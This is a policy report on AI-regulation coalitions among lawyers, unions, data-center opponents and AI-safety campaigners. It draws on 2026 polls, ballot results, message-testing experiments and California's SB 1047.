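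These laws probably passed more easily because the harm is more vivid. The American Psychological Association had warned federal regulators that chatbots posing as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. A tenant who misses a court deadline on a chatbot's advice attracts less attention. Most of the health laws also target impersonation, which is easier to define than advice. They protect patients, but also protect therapists from a cheap competitor. But they regulate what a chatbot offers the public, so a state can pass one without testing any model for dangerous capabilities.

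### Why a license protects partners better than juniors

Licensing helps keep chatbots from taking lawyers' clients, but partners, the senior lawyers who own a firm, can still give junior lawyers' work to AI as long as a licensed lawyer checks the result and takes responsibility for it. Large firms have traditionally had a few partners above many associates, the junior lawyers whose hours the firm bills to clients. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that automation threatens this structure and removes the routine work associates learn from. Firms could end up with lawyers who supervise AI without the experience to recognize its mistakes.

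In April 2026, Thomson Reuters surveyed more than 1,800 law students for its *2026 Law Student Pulse Survey*, and 47% expected entry-level jobs to decline. More than half (55%) thought AI would harm new lawyers' ability to develop independent judgment, while 24% thought it would help. One student described meeting a partner at a large firm whose practice group had not needed new associates for several years because its AI tools worked so well, though this is a secondhand story about one group. Thomson Reuters also asked students whether they would accept a job without "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which is its own trademark.

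Many junior lawyers who already have jobs are calmer. Law360 found that 55% of junior lawyers at firms and 41% of those in-house were not very or not at all concerned about losing their jobs to AI. Across all career stages, 54% of in-house lawyers were concerned about AI taking white-collar jobs, compared with 29% of firm lawyers. Companies that employ in-house lawyers may see the legal department as a cost to cut, whereas firms earn their income from legal work.

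The difference between students and junior firm lawyers may come from how firms shrink. A firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, so the loss of jobs falls on people who are not yet lawyers and have little say in a bar association. *Threat Or Opportunity* (Lerner, 2026) reports that both early-career and senior attorneys told Law360 that AI could replace work juniors usually do.

Seniority makes less difference to lawyers' worries about errors. In the LexisNexis survey, 86% of senior leaders and 82% of mid-level and junior staff were concerned about fabricated information, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Leaders used AI more for drafting (62% against 51%). Bloomberg Law, another seller of legal research, surveyed more than 700 lawyers and concluded in *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) that AI was not eroding their skills. But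 many of those lawyers presumably learned their trade before AI could do the routine parts, so the finding is weak evidence of how people who start now will learn.

### Catastrophic risk

Bar associations have written a lot about AI, but none seems to have taken a position on catastrophic risk. The American Bar Association (ABA) comes closest. In 2023 it urged organizations that design, develop or deploy AI to keep their systems under meaningful human authority and oversight, be accountable for the harm those systems cause, and document the risks, according to ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*. Applied to the most capable models, those principles would support much of what safety regulation requires. But the ABA wrote them for AI in general, and the bill it now backs is the No Fakes Act, which would penalize unauthorized digital copies of people's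 voices and likenesses.

Other work by bar associations has focused more on lawyers' own practice. LawSites' *AI Has Moved from Experiment to Infrastructure for the Legal Profession* (2025) describes the final report of the ABA's AI task force as an assessment of how AI is reshaping the profession. A resolution in the Canadian Bar Association's *AI’s Impact on the Legal Profession* (2026) commits the association to advocating for clear AI governance, but only "in the legal profession".

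Some lawyers have gone further. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton called for urgent international efforts to regulate AI after warnings from the heads of AI companies. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI.

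There is almost no polling on lawyers' views of the subject. The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) asked 84 people from its editor's professional network whether artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026. Eight said yes and 65 said no. The respondents were lawyers, academics and people in legal technology who knew more about AI than most lawyers, and they were asked about timing rather than danger.

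Lawyers already work under a system similar to the one safety advocates want for AI developers, with binding duties, reports to a regulator and penalties for failure, so they might find incident reporting for developers reasonable. But the profession most wants legislators to protect it against chatbots that give legal advice. A state can grant that protection in a separate bill, which would have the same effect on a coalition as a carve-out.

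## Construction unions and the opponents of data centers

Lawyers mostly want protection from AI, but many construction workers, including electricians, plumbers and ironworkers, earn their living by building the data centers where AI companies train and run their models. Many residents don't want a data center nearby. Unions are divided, because some in other industries expect AI to harm their members and want construction to stop.

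### The work that data centers bring

Data centers account for only 2.3% of American construction spending (Bloomberg Law, *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, 2026), but they are growing while much of the industry shrinks. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier (Mills Rodrigo, *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, 2026). In July, data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction.

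Contractors estimate that about a third of data center construction is union work, three times the share in construction overall, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). About 700 union tradespeople were working on OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Michigan by August, and the companies expected thousands more.

The jobs last only as long as the building work. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) estimated that one project it supports would bring four years of steady work and let it recruit more than 300 apprentices, according to IBEW Local 1837's *Articles from IBEW News*. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so the recruits would finish training at about the time the job ended and then need another site. A ban on new construction therefore threatens even members who have plenty of work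 today. Todd Vachon, who directs a labor education program at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that without construction, members live on unemployment benefits until those run out.

### Unions on both sides

In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against data center bans that "would eliminate critical opportunities for union workers". Besides building data centers, its members make the transformers, switchgear and batteries used in them, according to IBEW's *Essential to the Future of AI* (2026). In September the IBEW and four other building unions joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data center operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance plans campaigns in seven states.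 It offers to help officials write standards for data centers in the hope of preventing moratoriums (temporary bans on new construction).

The nurses' union, National Nurses United, wants a national moratorium. It mainly objects to software in hospitals, arguing that employers use AI to allocate beds and schedule shifts so that they can cut staff and control nurses' work (National Nurses United, 2026). The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has endorsed the same moratorium bill, citing the safety of local communities and of humanity. Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office workers, argued in September that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. He was answering an IBEW official who had told *New York Times* readers that they needed data centers if they wanted to keep using Instagram, online banking and chatbots.

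Other unions are in between. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, wants a slowdown, but her union had not endorsed the moratorium by June. A resolution put to the August convention of AFSCME, the public employees' union, asked the union's affiliates to consider supporting state and local moratoriums. AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) gives water, electricity costs, tax subsidies, pollution and noise as the reasons. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, are instead fighting to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the road unless a human safety operator is on board, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

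Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, has said that warnings of AI extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. She wants strict rules on AI, but her union does not support the data center moratorium and trains teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The nurses support the moratorium but talk mostly about staffing, surveillance and public health. So a union's position on data centers does not reliably show how much its leaders worry about catastrophic risk.

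### The AFL-CIO's position and its bill

Most of these unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers. In a June convention resolution, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), the federation demanded that companies build and run data centers with union labor, pay their fair share of energy and water costs, and disclose more about their operations. It did not call for a moratorium. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, had earlier called the choice between workers and communities a false one. Nelson thought the resolution fell short.

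The same resolution sets out eight principles for AI:

- stronger bargaining rights
- limits on harmful uses of AI at work
- copyright protection
- job training
- a voice for workers in AI research
- transparency and accountability
- good practice in government purchasing
- civil rights and democratic integrity

The copyright principle gives artists' unions a stake in the program. None of the eight principles is specifically about testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, although the federation also promises to stop companies from releasing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies".

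In late October the AFL-CIO said it was writing its own AI bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). "Data centers will be built," Shuler said. By treating construction as settled, the federation can bargain over wages, electricity bills and the use of AI at work without forcing its members to take sides for or against data centers. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the data centers "would still be getting built".

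The claim that data centers will be built anyway is a reasonable argument against a union boycott, since companies could hire non-union workers, but a weak one against a legal ban, which would bind every contractor. If construction were inevitable, the building unions would not need to lobby against bans. SMACNA's *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026) reports that unions have influenced or helped defeat proposed restrictions in Illinois, Pennsylvania, Colorado and Maine. SMACNA represents sheet metal contractors, who also gain from the work. In Colorado, the AFL-CIO belonged to a labor coalition that argued one bill would make the state the hardest in the country to build in, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

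### The votes of November 3

The building unions had much less success when residents voted directly. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all 41 as restrictions, but 13 would have helped or endorsed the industry. The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes. The breakdown below combines categories from Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

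| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as a limit on size | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory vote for data centers | 7 | Failed |
| Approval of a particular site or project | 6 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

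Nine of the measures were advisory, and 21 were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio cities banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Voters in Illinois and Maine, where unions had helped weaken or defeat statewide limits, sided against the industry in every local contest. The few dozen members a union can send to a legislative hearing are too few to outvote a town.

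The measures came up mostly where a company had proposed a project or opponents had already organized, so the results overstate opposition in an average town. But opposition is also wide nationally. The share of Americans opposed to a local data center rose from 49% in March to 61% in July in the Annenberg survey that Jacobin cites, and was 71% in an October Heatmap poll. Governors of both parties have followed public opinion. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted approvals after years of recruiting the industry. President Trump still defends the industry.

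### Polls on safety rules

In the last two weeks of the campaign, the Republican polling firm Inquire surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio about ten proposed AI rules. Each rule had at least 73% support in both states. A rule to stop enemies from getting the most dangerous AI had the most support, at 94% in Iowa and 93% in Ohio. Government safety testing before release had 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. Bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on instructions for self-harm had the least support, between 73% and 77%. The firm did not ask about the AFL-CIO's bill, which the federation was still writing.

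Inquire's memo does not identify who paid for the poll. This matters because a sponsor can choose which proposals to test and how to word them, and the memo also advises candidates that they stand to benefit from backing safety measures. Its margin of error of 4.4 points matches the formula for a simple random sample of about 500 people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. King and Gavazzi (2026) provide an independent check in *Ohioans don't want AI to control us*, a survey of 501 Ohio adults for Ohio State University. People across the political spectrum wanted to use AI productively, regulate it and keep humans in control.

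One of Inquire's questions mentioned a drawback of safety measures, that the United States might not always be first in the global AI race. In both states, 67% said the country should pass reasonable safety measures anyway, while about a quarter preferred to put innovation first. That is nearly 20 points below support for safety testing, which Inquire asked about without mentioning a drawback, though the word "reasonable" made the safety option easier to choose. Republicans were more evenly divided, at 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio.

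Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 adults in October. In USC Schaeffer's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 78% said the same of data centers. So at least 54% gave both answers (76 + 78 − 100), and the true overlap is probably much larger, because the two figures were within two points of each other in every political group. They were 86% and 88% among Democrats, and 68% and 69% among Republicans. Among daily users of AI, both were 73%.

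A shared distrust of technology companies could explain this pattern. In the same survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centers. But 59% said the same of the national government, which would have to write and enforce any national rules.

### Is opposition to data centers support for safety regulation?

Residents mostly complain about effects on their town. *AI Data Centers* (Mayo, 2026), a guide for North Dakotans, lists the electric bill, water and noise as the most common worries. Conservative farmers and ranchers have joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing data centers, and they share concerns about drought and shrinking farmland, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable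 message* (Betz, 2026) also lists AI's economic impact among voters' concerns, along with energy bills and land use. These accounts do not show how many people would still object if their own bills stayed the same.

In an American Infrastructure Alliance poll of Ohio, 67% had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18% a favorable one, but the balance reversed for data centers that pledged to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. The alliance has an interest in that result, and it told respondents about benefits that a real project might not deliver. Even so, the poll suggests that developers can split the opposition by paying for their own power, which would satisfy some residents without any safety testing of AI models.

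A local ban is not safety regulation in the sense used here, because it puts no duty on AI developers and a company can build in the next county. A national halt would be closer, since it would limit development. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, and without new data centers, developers would have to divide a nearly fixed supply between training new models and serving users of existing ones. But a halt would not prevent a company from training a dangerous model on machines it already had, building abroad, or finding methods that need less computing power. It would also slow services that pose no catastrophic risk.

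The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, tries to join opposition to data centers with support for AI regulation. It would halt construction and upgrades "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation" (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). That legislation would have to ensure, among other things, that AI is safe and effective (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). This would give residents who care only about water a reason to tolerate the halt, and companies a reason to accept AI rules to end it. But the House version had only nine co-sponsors in June, all Democrats, and was unlikely to pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

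The bill also turns the building unions into opponents of a safety measure. They might have little reason to fight rules on model testing or incident reports, which would not stop any building project, although their partnership with OpenAI could make them reluctant to support such rules. They could more easily reach a deal with residents. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, a toolkit for stopping or slowing data centers, but the institute also advises towns that do accept a data center to require local union labor. Minnesota and Washington have considered tying data center tax breaks to construction wages, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A deal on wages, water and electricity would give unions and residents much of what they want but leave AI models unregulated.

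### Petitions and marches

Local disputes seem to draw far more people than the fear of extinction does. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London in the largest protest until then by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in one small Pennsylvania town, and the project collapsed.

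Signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day, so 1,800 signatures may represent less effort than 300 marchers. Organizers could also collect signatures over weeks. But the signatures came mainly from one small community, while marchers could come from all over Britain, so the petition probably reached a far larger share of the people it was aimed at. The choice of examples also affects the comparison, because the petition stands out among many local campaigns for having succeeded.

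The residents also had a better chance of winning, because a local refusal could stop the one project they opposed. The marchers wanted governments to restrain an international industry, which no official in London could grant that day. People may turn out more readily when they can win, even if the danger worries them less. A fairer comparison would ask the same people to sign petitions on both subjects, with an equally realistic chance of success.

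## Experiments on whether one AI worry crowds out another

Some critics of AI companies suspect that talk of extinction draws support away from other causes, although opponents of data centers have turned out more people than campaigners against extinction have. These critics think every headline about AI wiping out humanity leaves less room for headlines about lost jobs or copied drawings. The reverse is also possible, since people worried about losing their jobs may have no patience for a danger that nobody has yet seen. If either suspicion is right, illustrators and extinction campaigners compete for attention and would struggle to form a lasting coalition.

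### The distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of the argument from the press. A 2023 *Nature* editorial said that talk of doomsday fuels an AI race between nations and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate over regulation. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent industry critic, saw such talk as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also wanted attention kept on current problems, so the argument appeals to both critics and executives of the industry. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

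Swoboda and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it brings hype and investment to AI, lets executives who favor self-regulation dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't yet exist. The second is that these effects draw effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does, and the extra money could also pay for work on present problems. One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is known for an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their criticism is fair, but the four effects may still exist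 even though critics have not proved them.

The usual explanation for crowding out is that people can give AI only so much time and worry, so the more they give to one danger, the less they have for the others. Researchers can test this by showing a randomly chosen group news about AI causing human extinction, then asking that group and a control group about present harms. If attention is limited in this way, the people who read about extinction should be less worried about present harms than the control group. They should be at least as worried if people can take on one worry without reducing another.

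### Testing the claim with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran this test three times with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey website, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

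Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the February survey, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realized that this question mixed up what AI can do with what it will do, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The p-values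 are adjusted for the large number of tests, and values below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
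| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, and they did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. Six of the seven ratings of present harms rose, but only one rise was statistically significant.

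The exception is the May result for impact, which narrowly missed significance. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction argument predicts. The larger June survey did not repeat the result. Judging by the p-values, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, and their average is −0.16, with a 95% interval from about −0.36 to +0.05. The data are still consistent with a small distraction effect, of at most about a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

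Participants in the June survey thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to, yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Hardly anyone would say that human extinction matters no more than misinformation, so participants may have been unable to take the extinction scenarios literally, or may have lowered the score because they didn't expect extinction to happen. Either way, the impact ratings are a weak measure of how bad people think each outcome would be.

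The ratings also did not force participants to choose between dangers. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, but cannot attend a union meeting and a PauseAI march on the same evening. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank outcomes in the first two surveys, but their published test of the distraction claim uses the ratings. The test measures the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Their examples of present harms include bias, misinformation and job losses but not copyright. They report only the effects of the extinction headlines, so it remains open whether reading about lost jobs makes people worry less about extinction.

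Some readers drew stronger conclusions than the experiments support. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about extinction, cited them to declare the distraction claim untrue. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

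### Lawmakers, funders and newspapers

The four effects in the distraction argument concern investors, executives and politicians, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. If a legislative committee has 20 hearing days a year and spends 15 of them on rogue AI, it has five left for copyright, layoffs and everything else, even if every member is as worried about those subjects as before. Foundations with fixed budgets and newspapers with one front page face the same constraint. But a legislature can create a second committee, and a frightening story can bring in donors who would otherwise have given nothing to AI causes. So talk of extinction could either reduce or increase the attention institutions give to jobs.

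Researchers could test for crowding out by counting hearing days, grants and articles on each subject before and after an event such as the 2023 extinction statement. The closest evidence so far is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which used Google searches as a rough measure of public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out in May 2023 but stayed extremely low overall, and an international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. So few people looked up AI extinction that it could hardly have crowded out other worries among the public, but it could have done so among officials, who follow AI policy more closely.

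Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that rival accounts of AI's future can narrow the policies governments consider. They compared one text each from extinction campaigners, believers in faster AI development, and scholars of present harms. The comparison shows how differently the three camps define the problem, but three manifestos can't show that any government changed its priorities.

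The debate of September 2026 may be an example of one AI worry crowding out another. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could escape human control, the company's chief executive called for slower development and the heads of rival companies agreed. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, consider the companies' agenda too narrow, because AI that stays under control can still take people's jobs and enrich a few firms. That is a reasonable complaint about who sets the agenda, but to show distraction they would need evidence that governments would otherwise have spent September on jobs.

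### Job losses, profits and strict rules

Sacchi and Buzzelli also tested how the economic effects of AI change the rules people want. They surveyed 24,493 people in 11 countries: the United States, Britain, South Korea and eight countries in continental Europe. Their article dates the survey to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another, but both are before the debate of September 2026. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

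The survey described different scenarios for jobs and profits and asked how strictly governments should regulate AI at work. People wanted the strictest rules when AI eliminated jobs without raising firms' profits. Their demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed preferences across the political spectrum. Supporters of the radical right reacted to it as much as anyone.

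People seem to have considered whether the job losses brought any benefit. If resentment of corporate greed were the main motive, demand for strict rules should have been highest when firms profited from replacing workers, but it was not. People may assume that some profit reaches them through wages, taxes or lower prices, or they may see job losses without profit as a sign of bad management.

An American poll reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* gives a different impression. In it, 55% agreed that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates, nearly double the share who preferred to let the market set profits. Nearly 60% chose support for workers displaced by AI, including 67% of Harris voters and 50% of Trump voters. Fairness arguments seem to persuade people when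 they are about compensating those who lose their jobs. But the statement about profits also included paying for lost jobs, and some people may have agreed only with that half, so it is less clear whether a limit on profits would be as popular by itself.

Concern about jobs could fade if the news improved. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a 37-country survey by Pew Research Center, which suggests that public expectations in most countries are currently closer to the job-loss scenario, the one that raises demand for rules. Companies that can point to new jobs may be able to weaken that demand without offering any safeguards. Sacchi and Buzzelli also asked about rules for workplaces, so their experiment doesn't show whether job losses would increase support for safety testing of the most capable models.

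### Which messages move people to act

Campaigners need to know which worry leads people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. The questions asked which message would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which would make them least likely to. Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average.

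Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Messages about mental health, inequality and existential risk were more often people's last choice than their first, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The negative score for mental health was due to a single badly received message, and three messages are too few to judge a theme reliably. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it did worst in every group.

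This method shows only which messages people prefer, so one of the 18 would have ranked first even if none had affected people. It also makes people choose between themes, so it cannot show whether one of a person's worries adds to another or crowds it out.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction move few people. People avoid reminders of their own death and defend their existing beliefs when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. And they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nothing like it has ever happened. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

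The message test casts doubt on two of them. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that tense world events helped the weapons messages. People aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably retired, responded especially strongly to messages about jobs. People without children ranked messages about children second. Both groups may have been thinking of relatives, but they were not responding to a threat to their own job or child.

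Abstraction seems the better explanation, because bombs and lost jobs are easier to picture than an AI takeover. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post about an earlier test, recommended stories with a human face. An experiment on other subjects suggests that this advice has limits. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people used an AI to help them write stories about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it changed their policy views much more on satellites (0.54) than on science funding (0.16). Campaigners could make extinction feel close and still not win support for a law.

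Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, got a similar result for extinction with a different method. In March 2026 it ran a randomized experiment with 3,467 British adults, who read about AI harms and reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the messages made little difference. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, so their results don't show whether one would have had more effect than a message about jobs in the United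 States.

Both tests that ranked extinction last came from people who want the public to mobilize. Two of the four people who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for the groups most likely to act on AI risks, and the paper says extinction warnings moved its own writers to act. In its Manifund funding pitch, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The result is more believable because these testers had no reason to want extinction warnings to fail. They are less neutral about whether public pressure works, since their advice depends on it.

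Warnings of extinction can still persuade people who spend time on them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Wilson, who advocates more public outreach, found that after about three minutes of reading about catastrophic risks, 79% of participants in a pilot said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. However, asking people whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes, and the Harvard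 audience had chosen to attend. These results suggest that extinction campaigners have more trouble getting people to listen than convincing those who do.

### From one person's worries to a shared law

The evidence suggests that a new worry about AI adds to a person's other worries without reducing them, at least over a few minutes and for the harms that Hoes and Gilardi measured. An illustrator who reads that AI could cause human extinction probably won't care less about her job, but these experiments didn't test whether she would care less about her copyright.

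None of the message tests shows whether one argument persuades people in different occupations. The American test was too small to compare artists with lawyers or electricians. Jobs seem the best topic for a common message, because they appealed as a theme to people past working age as well as to younger people, and because job losses changed preferences on both the left and the right in 11 countries. Broad occupational classes also barely differed in their support for regulation in the seven-country experiment.

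The wide appeal of the jobs issue doesn't guarantee political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Many would presumably tell a pollster that AI threatens employment, but respond by retraining rather than contacting a legislator.

Messages about weapons are closer to the subject of safety regulation. They appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which fits the support in Iowa and Ohio for keeping dangerous AI from enemies. A campaign about weapons might persuade conservatives to support testing models for dangerous capabilities, but it could also lead them to want export controls and no duties on American companies.

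Trippenbach and colleagues propose a less direct route, in which campaigners start with harms people already recognize, such as chatbots that endanger children, and press for remedies that would also reduce catastrophic risks: safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that the effort could get no further than shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

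## California: actors and AI safety groups behind the same bill, 2024 to 2026

Campaigners in California had already tried a more direct route in 2024, when actors, unions and AI safety groups all supported a bill that was openly about catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next session had a separate bill for each of the three worries, so California offers a rare chance to see which groups got something they wanted and whether they kept helping each other.

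### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). The bill would have required their developers to adopt a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, assess its risks and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). The state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

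Three groups co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic fairness; and Encode Justice, a youth organization. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) lists supporters of the bill including the state labor federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 70 academics and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies.

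The employees wrote to Newsom in a personal capacity that companies could feasibly test their strongest models for severe harms and guard against them. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also supported the bill, which would have protected whistleblowers. The employees who signed the letter took more of a risk than those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later, because they endorsed binding duties that several of their employers were lobbying against.

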